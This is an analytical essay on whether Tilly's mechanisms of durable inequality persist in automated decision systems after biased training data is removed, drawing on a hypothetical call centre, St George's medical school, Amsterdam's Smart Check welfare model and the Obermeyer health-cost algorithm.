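# Tilly's four mechanisms of durable inequality in automated decision systems, and which of them survive the removal of biased training data

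## Tilly's theory and how an automated decision is made

An automated decision system is a computer model that scores or sorts people, together with the cut-offs, staff and procedures that turn its output into a decision. Employers use such systems to screen applicants and set pay, lenders to grant credit, welfare offices to check claims, and police forces to choose whom or where to watch. The results often differ by sex, race or citizenship. The usual explanation is bias in the training data, the past records from which a model learns to link features of people to an outcome. If past managers underrated women, a model trained on their ratings will tend to underrate women too. The obvious remedy is to remove the bias from the records.

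The sociologist Charles Tilly (1999) argued in *Durable Inequality*, first published in 1998, that lasting inequality between groups comes from four mechanisms that people build into organisations, and only secondarily from prejudice. If he is right and his argument also applies to automated systems, some of the gap between groups should remain even if all bias were removed from the training data.

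### What Tilly set out to explain

Tilly began with a difference in height. Around 1800, poor fourteen-year-olds whom London's Marine Society recruited for naval service averaged 4 feet 3 inches. Boys of the same age entering the Royal Military Academy at Sandhurst, who came from the healthier part of the aristocracy and gentry, averaged about 5 feet 1 inch. Childhood nutrition accounted for much of the gap. The measured difference was real, and social arrangements had helped to produce it.

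The book is about durable inequality, meaning inequality that lasts from one encounter to the next, and especially inequality that persists over whole careers, lifetimes and the histories of organisations. The inequality must also follow a socially recognised boundary between paired groups, such as female and male, aristocrat and plebeian, or citizen and foreigner, rather than a scale from poorer to richer. Unequal advantage along such a boundary is categorical inequality. Some people, such as those of mixed race and certified refugees, do not fall clearly on one side, and in many situations the boundary does not matter. Still, Tilly claimed that large inequalities in advantage correspond mainly to such categories and much less to individual differences in talent or effort.

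In Tilly's theory, categories produce much of what looks like individual difference. Segregated and unequal schools give children different capacities, and two newcomers to a job perform differently when fellow workers help one and obstruct the other.

The people who draw these boundaries run organisations, a term Tilly used broadly enough to include households, religious sects and bands of mercenaries as well as firms and governments. They have to decide practical questions such as whom to hire, how to sort students and whose rights to honour, and they seldom intend to produce inequality. Using a category that everybody already recognises is a convenient way to make these decisions.

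### The four mechanisms

Exploitation occurs when people who control a resource enlist others' effort to draw value from it, and keep part of the value that this effort adds. In chapter 4, *Modes of Exploitation*, Tilly (1998) took South Africa as the main case. Military victory had left the British in control of enormous resources, and they needed African labour for farms, urban services and, above all, gold and diamond mines. They also needed the African population to stay subordinate. The solution, which took shape over decades and hardened under apartheid, was to draw sharp lines between populations, build those lines into the structure of the state, and use taxation, land seizure and compulsion to attach unequal economic and legal positions to them. Black workers thus worked on resources that whites controlled and did not receive the full return on their effort. No consistent set of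 beliefs drove the system. The racial distinctions shifted over time, and organisational convenience overrode what people believed.

In opportunity hoarding, the members of a network confine the use of a valuable resource to themselves, without needing command over other people's labour. The resource has to be renewable, open to monopoly, supportive of what the network does, and made more valuable by the way the network works. Tilly (1998), in *How to Hoard Opportunities*, followed migrants from the Italian village of Roccasecca to Mamaroneck, New York, where relatives brought relatives into landscape gardening until Italian-Americans had nearly the whole trade. They shut other workers out but did not live off those workers' effort, so the case hardly counts as exploitation.

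Other migrants from the same village went to Lyon, found factory jobs, and within a generation differed from the rest of the French working class by little more than their names. David Burley, in *A Durable Question*, a review of the book, regrets that Tilly never explains why one group came to need a boundary and the other did not. Still, the contrast suggests that a shared origin is not enough to create a boundary, and that the group must also have something worth keeping from outsiders.

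In emulation, an organisation copies an established unequal arrangement from elsewhere instead of devising its own. As South African mining moved from site to site, the companies recreated the same repressive structure at each one, which spread segregation across the country. In *Book Review of Durable Inequality*, David Grusky gives the example of firms that treated secretarial work as women's work. They fell back on a model already in wide use rather than each discovering independently that it was profitable. Copying is attractive because a new arrangement takes time and money to devise, install and teach.

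Adaptation consists of the daily routines that people build on an unequal arrangement, such as mutual aid, courtship and gathering information. Grusky mentions friendships at work, which even exploited workers value and try to keep. Once people have such routines, even those the arrangement harms would lose something by giving it up.

In practice the mechanisms operate together. Tilly described a small manufacturer whose founder divides the work into distinct jobs, as other firms in the trade do, and recruits for each job from one well-marked group. As the firm grows, the established workers tell friends and relatives about vacancies and help them once they arrive. The founder's choice is an example of emulation, sharing vacancies by word of mouth is opportunity hoarding, and helping the newcomers is adaptation. Because of this help, the newcomers prove more reliable than people hired without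 such connections, and eventually both the owner and the workers believe that this group is naturally suited to the job. An accurate record of performance at this firm would show a gap between the groups.

### How the mechanisms fit together

In *Metatheoretical Foundations of Charles Tilly's Durable Inequality* (1999), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright reconstructed the theory as three problems, each arising from the solution to the previous one.

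1. Resources are scarce and others want them, so those who have access must find a way to secure and increase their rewards. Exploitation and opportunity hoarding do this.

2. Both practices harm other people and are therefore hard to keep up. Exploiters and hoarders need to know who their allies are, whom to trust and whom to keep out, and they need reliable enforcement. Categories make all of this cheaper.

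3. A category that helps the people on top also tells the people below who their natural allies are, and so makes resistance cheaper too. Emulation and adaptation reduce the danger. An arrangement that exists everywhere looks inevitable, and people who have fitted their lives to it are less likely to organise against it.

The second step depends on the distinction between interior and exterior categories. Interior categories are divisions that an organisation makes itself, such as manager and worker, while exterior categories, such as race, gender or citizenship, come from the surrounding society. An organisation saves effort when it matches interior categories to exterior ones. *Past and Future Inequalities* (2001), a later article by Tilly, gives the example of a firm that hires women as workers and men as bosses, so that the gender hierarchy outside the firm reinforces the hierarchy inside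 it.

Wright reads each step as a functional explanation, one that accounts for an arrangement by the problem it solves, and not everyone accepts explanations of that kind. The reconstruction is still useful because it distinguishes the mechanisms that establish categorical inequality (exploitation and hoarding) from those that spread it and hold it in place (emulation and adaptation). If that distinction is right, emulation and adaptation need an existing inequality to work on, so whether they could sustain a gap after biased training data is removed depends partly on whether anything unequal is left to copy or get used to.

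Tilly also held that mistaken beliefs reinforce the four mechanisms but do little to start them. A rise or fall in racist, sexist or xenophobic attitudes should therefore have rather little effect on durable inequality, while new organisational forms, such as different categories or a different link between categories and rewards, should have a large effect. This practical consequence is the main reason to apply the theory to automated systems. Critics dispute that beliefs matter so little, and the book cannot settle the point by itself. Tilly offered its main assertions as working hypotheses, and conceded in *Errors, Durable and Otherwise* (2000), a reply to critics, that none of its many examples was evidence in a strong sense.

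A biased rating in a personnel file is roughly a written record of a prejudiced attitude, so correcting the file is a little like changing the attitude after the fact. The choice of what to predict, the cut-off and the staff who act on the scores, however, all belong to the organisational form. The parallel is imperfect, since managers' ratings also depend on who gets to rate whom, which is also a matter of organisation. But if it holds even approximately, cleaning the data should reduce inequality less than people hope, and reorganising the decision should reduce it more.

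### An automated decision, step by step

According to *Past and Future Inequalities*, much writing on inequality pictures a queue in which individuals pass a checkpoint one at a time while a monitor scans them, matches their attributes against templates and sends them down different channels. Tilly thought that real queues like this were special cases and depended on extensive organisational infrastructure. An automated decision system is such a checkpoint, and most of its infrastructure is invisible to the person it scores.

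A hypothetical firm receives 1,000 applications for call centre jobs, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. Half of the applicants in each group could do the work.

The firm first chooses a target, the quantity that the model is to predict. Here the target is whether a worker performs well in the first year. The firm could have chosen sales or length of stay instead, and a different target would favour different people. Next it gathers the files of people who have already worked there. It has no such files for applicants it turned away. Each file contains a label, the outcome recorded for that person. Since the firm has no direct measure of good performance, the label is the mark a manager gave, "good" or "poor", which may not match how well the person actually performed.

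Each file also contains features, the facts that the model may use as inputs, such as test results, schooling, previous jobs and home address. Some features, called proxies, carry information about group membership without naming the group. Home address is a proxy where the groups live in different districts.

In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs the model computes from the features match the labels as closely as possible. This procedure does not distinguish marks that managers gave fairly from those they gave unfairly. The finished model then computes a score from a new applicant's features, usually an estimate of how likely that person is to earn the label "good".

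To use scores in hiring, the firm has to set a cut-off, perhaps based on how many interviews it can conduct. The cut-off splits applicants into recommended and not recommended, which in Tilly's terms is a new interior category. A recruiter then acts on the recommendation, overrides it, or never looks at applicants below the cut-off. Finally, only the applicants who get the job generate new records, which the firm can use to train the next model.

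So an automated decision can go wrong in many places, only some of them in the data. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) traces harms from machine learning to choices in data generation, model building, evaluation and deployment, and warns that a term like "training data bias" can be too broad to be useful.

Now add the bias. Suppose that half of the firm's past workers in each group could do the job, and that managers marked all of the A workers correctly. They also marked the unable B workers correctly, but they marked 30% of the able B workers as poor. For every 500 past workers in each group, the invented figures are these:

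| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past workers | 500 | 500 |
| Able to do the job | 250 | 250 |
| Able, but marked "poor" | 0 | 75 |
| Marked "good" | 250 | 175 |
| Recorded success rate | 50% | 35% |

A model can reproduce this pattern if some feature, such as address, identifies the B workers whom managers marked down. If such a feature exists and the firm recommends everyone the model predicts will succeed, the firm will recommend 250 A applicants and 175 B applicants, and leave out 75 B applicants who could have done the job.

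A common way to express such a gap is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. For group B it is 35% divided by 50%, or 0.70. US federal guidelines on employee selection from 1978 treated a ratio below four fifths (0.8) as a warning sign of adverse impact, so this firm's ratio would call for an explanation. The ratio measures an outcome but does not identify its cause. It would be 0.70 if a recruiter had thrown away B applications at random, or if fewer B applicants had the skills.

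### Where the mechanisms could enter

*Durable Inequality* is about people, firms and states, and it predates the systems discussed here. Research on algorithms sometimes cites it. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a paper on algorithmic allocation under scarcity, credits Tilly with showing how organisational mechanisms turn small differences between groups into durable advantages. Assigning each of the four mechanisms to particular stages of an automated decision goes further. It is an interpretation of the theory that neither Tilly nor anyone else has established, and the fit is loose in places.

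Exploitation would enter mainly through the target and the cut-off, which the people in control use to specify what they want from everyone else. Suppose the call centre trained its model to predict which applicants would work hard for the lowest wage. Better data would only help it find them more accurately. A low selection rate is not in itself exploitation in Tilly's sense, however, because applicants the firm never hires produce no value for it to keep.

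Opportunity hoarding is more likely to enter through the past records, the features and the recruiter's decisions. If most current staff were hired through friends, the records describe one network, and a feature such as "referred by an employee" favors applicants who belong to it. The model itself belongs to no network, so the hoarding has to be done by the people who supply the records, give the referrals or know what the system rewards.

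Through emulation, a firm can adopt every stage at once by buying or copying a system that already has another organisation's target, features and cut-off. Adaptation comes later, as people adjust to the cut-off. Recruiters lose the habit of reading files below it, managers plan around the sort of worker who usually arrives, and some applicants stop applying. All of this affects who appears in the new records, even if every entry is correct.

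### The ideal data fix

A data fix is any change to the training records meant to stop a model from learning past bias, such as deleting, relabelling, reweighting or adding records, or dropping features. Real data fixes are a poor test of the theory because they are imperfect, so a gap that remains afterwards may only mean that the engineers missed something. The ideal data fix is a thought experiment that rules this out by assuming that every label is true and every group is fairly represented in the records, while the target and the organisation stay unchanged. One can then ask of each mechanism whether a gap still forms, and by what steps.

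There are already general arguments that a decision system without biased training data would still perpetuate inequality. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) holds that a fairer algorithm will have only a superficial effect on fundamental inequalities. According to *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024), a decision system can entrench existing inequalities without bias in the traditional sense and without any one person being to blame. Drawing on the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) argues that because status, resources and opportunities already follow visible social divisions, giving out further opportunities by likelihood of success will predictably reproduce those divisions and make them worse.

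Eidelson's argument requires only a real difference between the groups in how likely their members are to succeed, so it applies even when every label is correct. Tilly's small manufacturer had such a difference, because the insiders helped one another. The invented call centre starts without one, since half of each group can do the job and the managers' mistakes are the only source of the gap. This makes it close to the best possible case for cleaning the data. The ideal fix corrects the 75 wrong marks in every 500 B files, so if one of the four mechanisms still produces a gap at this firm, the old ratings cannot be the cause.

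## What removing biased training data does and leaves in place

Someone fixing a real dataset cannot tell from the numbers alone what is wrong with them. In the invented call centre's records, 50% of the A workers and 35% of the B workers are marked "good", and prejudiced managers caused that difference. Records can also be wrong in other ways, and a repair that suits one fault can be useless or harmful for another.

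### Four faults in the records

The call centre's records suffer from prejudiced labelling, but records can also be faulty because they cover too few people from one group. Suppose the managers had been fair, but the firm had files on 500 A workers and only 20 B workers. A model fitted to those files would mostly reflect what predicts success among A workers, and it would misjudge B applicants wherever the signs of ability differ. Over-representing a group can also do harm. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes police who watch one ethnic group more closely than others. Their files over-represent that group, and a model trained on those files links the group to crime.

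An accurate label can also measure the wrong quantity. Barocas and Selbst, in a paper on how data mining discriminates, pointed out that the choice of what to predict can put a group at a disadvantage. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic jams and late trains will delay them more often. The attendance records are accurate, but using lateness as the measure puts these workers at a disadvantage even if they outperform their colleagues at everything else.

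Finally, the labels may be true, measure exactly what the firm wants, and differ between the groups because the groups' lives differ. If the schools in B's district taught fewer of the skills a call centre needs, perhaps only 175 of the 500 B workers could really do the job. The file would then show 50% and 35%, the same figures the managers' prejudice produced, and no calculation on those marks could distinguish the two causes. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that, even with their own methods for detecting bias, it may be impossible to distinguish corrupted data from sound data that reflect a real difference between groups. Distinguishing them would require evidence from outside the file, such as an independent test of the past workers.

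By assumption, the ideal data fix removes prejudiced labels and thin coverage. It doesn't correct a system that predicts the wrong quantity or learns from an unequal world, because in both cases every label is already true.

### A medical school's admissions program

The clearest case of prejudiced labels comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which rejected three quarters of its applicants on their written applications alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor, found the reading slow and the results inconsistent. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote a program to imitate them. In 1979 the program and the assessors graded the same applicants, and their grades matched 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

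The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial on the case, reported that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. It stressed that the program had introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias already in the system.

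Franglen wrote his rules by hand, so his program was not a learned model in the modern sense, but like one, it was built to match past decisions and judged by how often it did. The 90 to 95% agreement that persuaded the administrators was partly agreement with the panel's prejudice, and a test against the panel's prejudiced decisions could not have exposed it. Ceccon and colleagues warn of the same problem in current practice, where developers often draw their training and test data from one biased source.

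A data fix that removed the deductions for name, birthplace and sex would have given many St George's applicants their points back. The school scrapped the program instead, as Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* reports. That left the problem of the people whom the program had imitated, and the problem was not limited to St George's, where 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster medical school. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to the 28 British medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other predictors, it found that minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to gain a place. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. This national study cannot show what happened at any one school, but the sort of judgement that Franglen's program copied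 had clearly continued after the school scrapped it.

### What each fix does to the file

The simplest fix is to remove the label for group A or B from the model's inputs. In the call centre this changes nothing, because home address still distinguishes the workers whom managers marked down from the others. At St George's there was no race label to remove. Removing proxies for group membership goes further, but many of them also carry information about ability.

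Relabelling works best when the correct labels are known. If an independent test identifies the 75 able B workers whom managers marked "poor", the firm changes those marks to "good". Each group then has 250 successes among 500 workers, or 50%. Address no longer predicts failure in the corrected file, so when a model is trained on it, the impact ratio among the 1,000 applicants rises from 0.70 to 1.

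Usually nobody knows which labels are wrong, so engineers relabel by statistics. They train a preliminary model, find the cases where its predictions are least certain, and switch labels among them until the groups' success rates match. In the call centre, they would change about 38 B workers from "poor" to "good" and about 38 A workers from "good" to "poor", making both rates roughly 42.5%. But managers had labelled every A worker correctly, so all the changed A labels would be false.

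Reweighting leaves the labels alone and changes how much each record counts in training. A common formula is

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

Here *a* is the group and *y* is the label. P(a) is the group's share of all records, P(y) is the label's share, and P(a, y) is the share of records with both. Multiplying P(a) by P(y) gives the share expected to have both if group and label were unrelated. The weight is this expected share divided by the actual share, so records count for more when their combination of group and label is rarer than expected.

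In the call centre each group makes up half of the records, and 425 of the 1,000 workers have the label "good". For A's good records the weight is 0.5 × 0.425 / 0.25, or 0.85. The others follow in the same way:

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "good" | 250 | 0.85 | 212.5 |
| A, "poor" | 250 | 1.15 | 287.5 |
| B, "good" | 175 | about 1.21 | 212.5 |
| B, "poor" | 325 | about 0.88 | 287.5 |

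After reweighting, both groups have a success rate of 42.5%, compared with 50% after correct relabelling. Reweighting equalises the rates without identifying which marks are wrong, so the 75 able B workers are still recorded as failures, each counting as 0.88 of a record instead of one.

How much reweighting helps depends on what information the model has. If address singles out exactly those 75 workers, every record with such an address is still labeled "poor", so the model learns the same rule even though those records now have less weight. The firm would go on recommending 250 A applicants and 175 B applicants. If address instead reveals only the group, and a test result reveals who is able, the scores change slightly. Before reweighting, 175 of the 250 able B workers are labeled "good", so a model that fits the records closely will score able B applicants at 70%. After reweighting, it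 will score them at 76% (212.5 out of about 279). Able A applicants score 100% both times, so a firm that has room for only 250 interviews and works down from the highest score would interview only A applicants before and after the fix. A cruder model that cannot treat each combination of features separately would respond more strongly to the weights. In real systems, the effect lies somewhere between none and complete.

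Resampling has much the same effect as reweighting, but it copies some records and leaves out others instead of giving them fractional weights. Engineers also use it when a group has too few records, by copying the ones it has. Copying 20 files from group B 25 times makes 500 files, but they still describe only 20 people.

Another approach is to delete harmful records. Influence methods estimate, for each training record, how the finished model would change without it. They approximate because retraining the model once for every record would take too long. Engineers then delete the records that contribute most to the gap between groups and train again. If they delete exactly the 75 false marks, the B file shrinks to 425 workers, of whom 175 are successes. That is only 41%, but the file is better than this figure suggests because every able B worker left in it has a correct label. Finding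 those 75 is difficult because an influence score measures a record's effect on the gap, not whether the record is true, and an accurate "poor" for a B worker may widen the gap too.

The last method adds synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble real ones. A generator fitted to the existing B files will reproduce their 35% success rate unless someone sets a different one. Adding 150 artificial successful B workers would raise the rate to 50%, since 325 of 650 records would then be labeled "good". That 50% is the engineer's belief about what the file ought to show. The belief is right in this invented firm, but if B's schools really had left fewer people able to do the job, the same step would make the model overestimate B applicants.

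### How much each fault matters

Ceccon and colleagues measured some of these effects by deliberately corrupting training data. They took seven well-known datasets, five tabular and two of medical images, and trained ordinary models with no fairness correction. They removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or switched some of the group's positive labels to negative, and then tested the models on unaltered data. Their main measure was the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between groups in the share of people with a true positive label whom the model classifies as positive. A gap of 0.20 means, for example, that the model correctly classifies 80% of these people in one group and 60% in the other.

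The table gives five of their eight comparisons. Proxy strength measures how well the remaining features predict group membership, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Data and groups | Untouched | Group removed entirely | 20% of positive labels switched | All switched | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Income, married and unmarried | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
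| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | nearly 1 |
| Reoffending, white and Black | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Employment, white and other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Removing people from the data mattered less than most writing on fairness assumes. Removing 80% of the women from the income data raised the gap between men and women only from 0.08 to 0.09, and removing every woman raised it to 0.21. Switching a fifth of the women's positive labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman. Managers at the call centre spoiled a somewhat larger share, 30%, of the able B workers' marks.

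False labels did the most harm where proxies were strong, because a model that can tell the groups apart applies the error only to the disadvantaged group. Otherwise, the error spreads to everyone. In the employment data, as the researchers switched more of the disadvantaged group's labels, the model also recognised fewer members of the advantaged group, so overall quality fell but the gap between the groups grew little.

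Ceccon and colleagues conclude that once a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, leaving the group out of training may serve it better than including it. Six of their eight comparisons point in this direction, but in most of them the difference is smaller than its margin of variation. Only the comparison of married and unmarried people is clear. A safer conclusion is that adding records of a neglected group does little good if the labels are bad.

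The first column of the table, which shows results before the researchers altered the data, matters more for Tilly's theory than the damage they did afterwards. Even with marital status withheld, the model was much less likely to correctly identify high earners who were unmarried than those who were married. The labels come from US census data rather than a manager's opinion, and in that data 45% of married people and 7% of unmarried people earned more than $50,000. A model that learns from such a difference will tend to classify unmarried people as lower earners, including those who do earn that much. Census answers can contain errors, and the researchers call the original data unbiased only in the sense that they had not tampered with it. Still, this looks like a case where the labels are accurate and the inequality they record is real.

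### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam is one of very few organisations that have tried to correct a model's training data, tested the model on live cases and let outsiders examine the results. The city began designing the model, a welfare model called Smart Check, in 2019.

When an Amsterdam resident applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, reduce the number of investigations, raise the share that were justified, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city had good reason to be careful, because a national childcare benefits system that used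 an algorithm for risk profiles had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over these accusations in 2021.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, including previous benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The training label was whether an application had been "investigation worthy", a term the city admitted its staff had applied subjectively.

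Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is an audit by an investigative newsroom, which sent its tests to the city and received totals for each group. The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model were these:

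| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. Non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch applicants on that measure, and people with a non-Western nationality fared almost twice as badly as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

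These percentages imply that investigators had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch cases worth investigating. The gap might reflect the investigators' prejudice, or a real difference in how often applications contained errors, perhaps because the forms are harder for newcomers. The file doesn't contain enough information to tell which. As long as the two rates differ, no imperfect model can satisfy all the measures at once, and improving one will worsen another.

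To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among the cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the remaining cases, as the formula above would. In a new test on the same applications, the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. But the gap in the share of mistaken flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened, and full-time parents, who already received a disproportionate share of wrongful flags, fared worse than before. The city had not tried to correct for either. It reported in *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

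The live pilot followed in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, which reversed the original pattern. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. It matches the pattern the city had found among its own caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, but that could be a coincidence. Because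 there were so few applications, chance may also explain part of the reversal.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias. Paul de Koning, who had managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, though he and others had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. The city went back to its caseworkers' process, which its own analysis had found biased.

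Reweighting in the Amsterdam pilot left every label as the investigators had written it, and investigators also judged which flags were "wrong", so the pilot did not test clean data. It shows that an adjustment made on one set of applicants may guarantee little for the next, but it does not show what would happen with true labels.

Data fixes have also worked better than that ending suggests. In the test on past applications, one round of reweighting removed nearly all of a twofold difference on the measure the city cared about. The work also led Amsterdam to measure the bias of its human process, which few public bodies do before they replace it. Where prejudiced marks cause the gap and somebody can establish the correct ones, as in the call centre, relabelling removes the whole gap. An organisation that skips this repair turns away able people for no reason, and Tilly's theory does not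 justify that.

### Accurate costs in place of illness

The best-known case of an accurate label that measures the wrong quantity comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial model to select patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Treating equally sick patients equally would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

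The model predicted what each patient would cost, which looked reasonable because sicker people tend to cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, and the health system spent less on them at the same level of illness. A low bill could therefore mean good health or poor access, and predicting bills did not require the model to distinguish between them.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the researchers and the manufacturer then worked together on a new target, which combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This target, rather than any of the methods described above, was the remedy, and it reduced the bias by more than four fifths on one measure.

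Whether that counts as a data fix is debatable. The developers replaced one column of labels with another and retrained the model, which in practice is hard to distinguish from relabelling. Ceccon and colleagues recommend this as a defence against label bias, advising practitioners to gather several possible targets and choose the one least likely to work against a group. But relabelling corrects a record that misstates a fact. An auditor who checked every bill against every payment would have found nothing to correct here, and the developers instead had to reconsider what the score was for.

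Whether the new labels corrected an error depends on what the hospitals and insurers wanted. If they wanted to find the sickest patients, cost was a poor measure of sickness, and the new labels were more accurate, like the corrected marks in the call centre. If they wanted to hold down spending, the cost labels were already right, and the remedy required the organisations to change their goal. An extra-care programme can serve both purposes, and the combined target partly reflected each.

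The ideal data fix holds the target constant, so by that definition the remedy was a change in the organisation. This means one of the largest improvements on record doesn't count as a data fix, and a broader definition would make data fixes look more effective. But the narrow definition separates two decisions that different people usually make. At the call centre, an engineer with a reliable test can correct the managers' marks without asking what the firm is hiring for, while whoever runs the firm decides whether to replace "performs well" with "completes the most calls per hour".

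## Whether a theory of categories fits systems that score individuals

After an engineer corrects the call centre's records, the model scores each applicant without data on who belongs to group A or B. Tilly's theory, however, is about boundaries between groups. If organisations increasingly decide by scores, the theory may describe a way of sorting people that is going out of use.

### The case that scores are replacing categories

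The sociologist Rogers Brubaker argues along these lines in *Comment and Reply* (Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues, *Theory and Social Inquiry*, 2025). The exchange concerns an earlier article in which Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman compared two ways of pricing risk in the United States. Car insurers put each driver in a class, such as unmarried women aged 20 with driver training who drove for pleasure, and charged everyone in the class the same rate. Lenders that used credit scores gave applicants points for several attributes and added them up, so two borrowers with quite different attributes could get the same total. Krippner and Hirschman thought this made collective protest less likely. In their account, disputes over sex discrimination persisted in insurance from the 1980s onwards, but faded in credit soon after lenders adopted scoring in the mid-1970s.

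Brubaker treats scoring as an alternative to classification. Classification ties what people get to what they are, such as women or foreigners, while scoring ties it to what they do, as recorded in data on their behaviour, and ranks them by degree. Lenders set cutoffs, but Brubaker considers these too local to create lasting social groups. The mortgage company Fannie Mae, for example, has six minimum scores between 620 and 720, depending on the loan, so a borrower can fall below one and above another.

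Brubaker concludes that even a perfectly impartial system would not reduce the degree of inequality and would only change how inequality relates to differences between people. If the call centre has 100 jobs and 1,000 applicants, correcting the managers' prejudiced old marks changes which 900 applicants go without a job, but not how many. He adds that categories were always a rough substitute for data that organisations lacked, so finer data may let organisations tie rewards more tightly to those differences.

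He is reasoning about a trend and gives no measurements. His conclusion is also about inequality as a whole, while Tilly's theory is about gaps between groups. An impartial system could narrow those gaps while the distance between winners and losers stayed the same or grew.

Brubaker (2015), in *Difference and Inequality*, distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of categorical inequality. In the weak sense, it is any significant gap between groups, whatever its cause. In the strong sense, someone hands out distinct bundles of rewards according to the group a person was born into or assigned to. He thinks the strong kind has become rare in liberal democracies, with citizenship as the main exception, while the weak kind is everywhere. Even a scrupulously neutral selection process can produce the weak kind if qualifications are unevenly spread across groups. So Brubaker would expect a model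 with perfect data to go on producing gaps between groups. He differs from Tilly on how these gaps arise, and doubts that strict exclusion by category still contributes much to them.

### Categories and attributes in the same data

In a comment on Krippner and Hirschman's article, Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy question whether classes and scores really differ. They take a textbook table of people in car accidents, divided by sex, location and seat belt use, and give each class a risk factor, which is the number of people injured divided by the number uninjured.

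| Class | Uninjured | Injured | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, town, no belt | 7,287 | 996 | 0.137 |
| Woman, town, belt | 11,587 | 759 | 0.066 |
| Woman, country, no belt | 3,246 | 973 | 0.300 |
| Woman, country, belt | 6,134 | 757 | 0.123 |
| Man, town, no belt | 10,381 | 812 | 0.078 |
| Man, town, belt | 10,969 | 380 | 0.035 |
| Man, country, no belt | 6,123 | 1,084 | 0.177 |
| Man, country, belt | 6,693 | 513 | 0.077 |

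An insurer could read this table as eight classes with a price for each, or break it down into attributes. Roughly, being a woman multiplies the factor by 1.7, being in the country by 2.1 and wearing no seat belt by 2.3. Multiplying the 0.035 for a belted man in town by all three gives about 0.29, close to the 0.300 in the table for an unbelted woman in the country. The insurer could then ignore the classes and score each driver from three numbers. Fourcade and Healy also add age and score ten randomly chosen people. The result looks like a list of personal scores, although it comes from the same kind of table.

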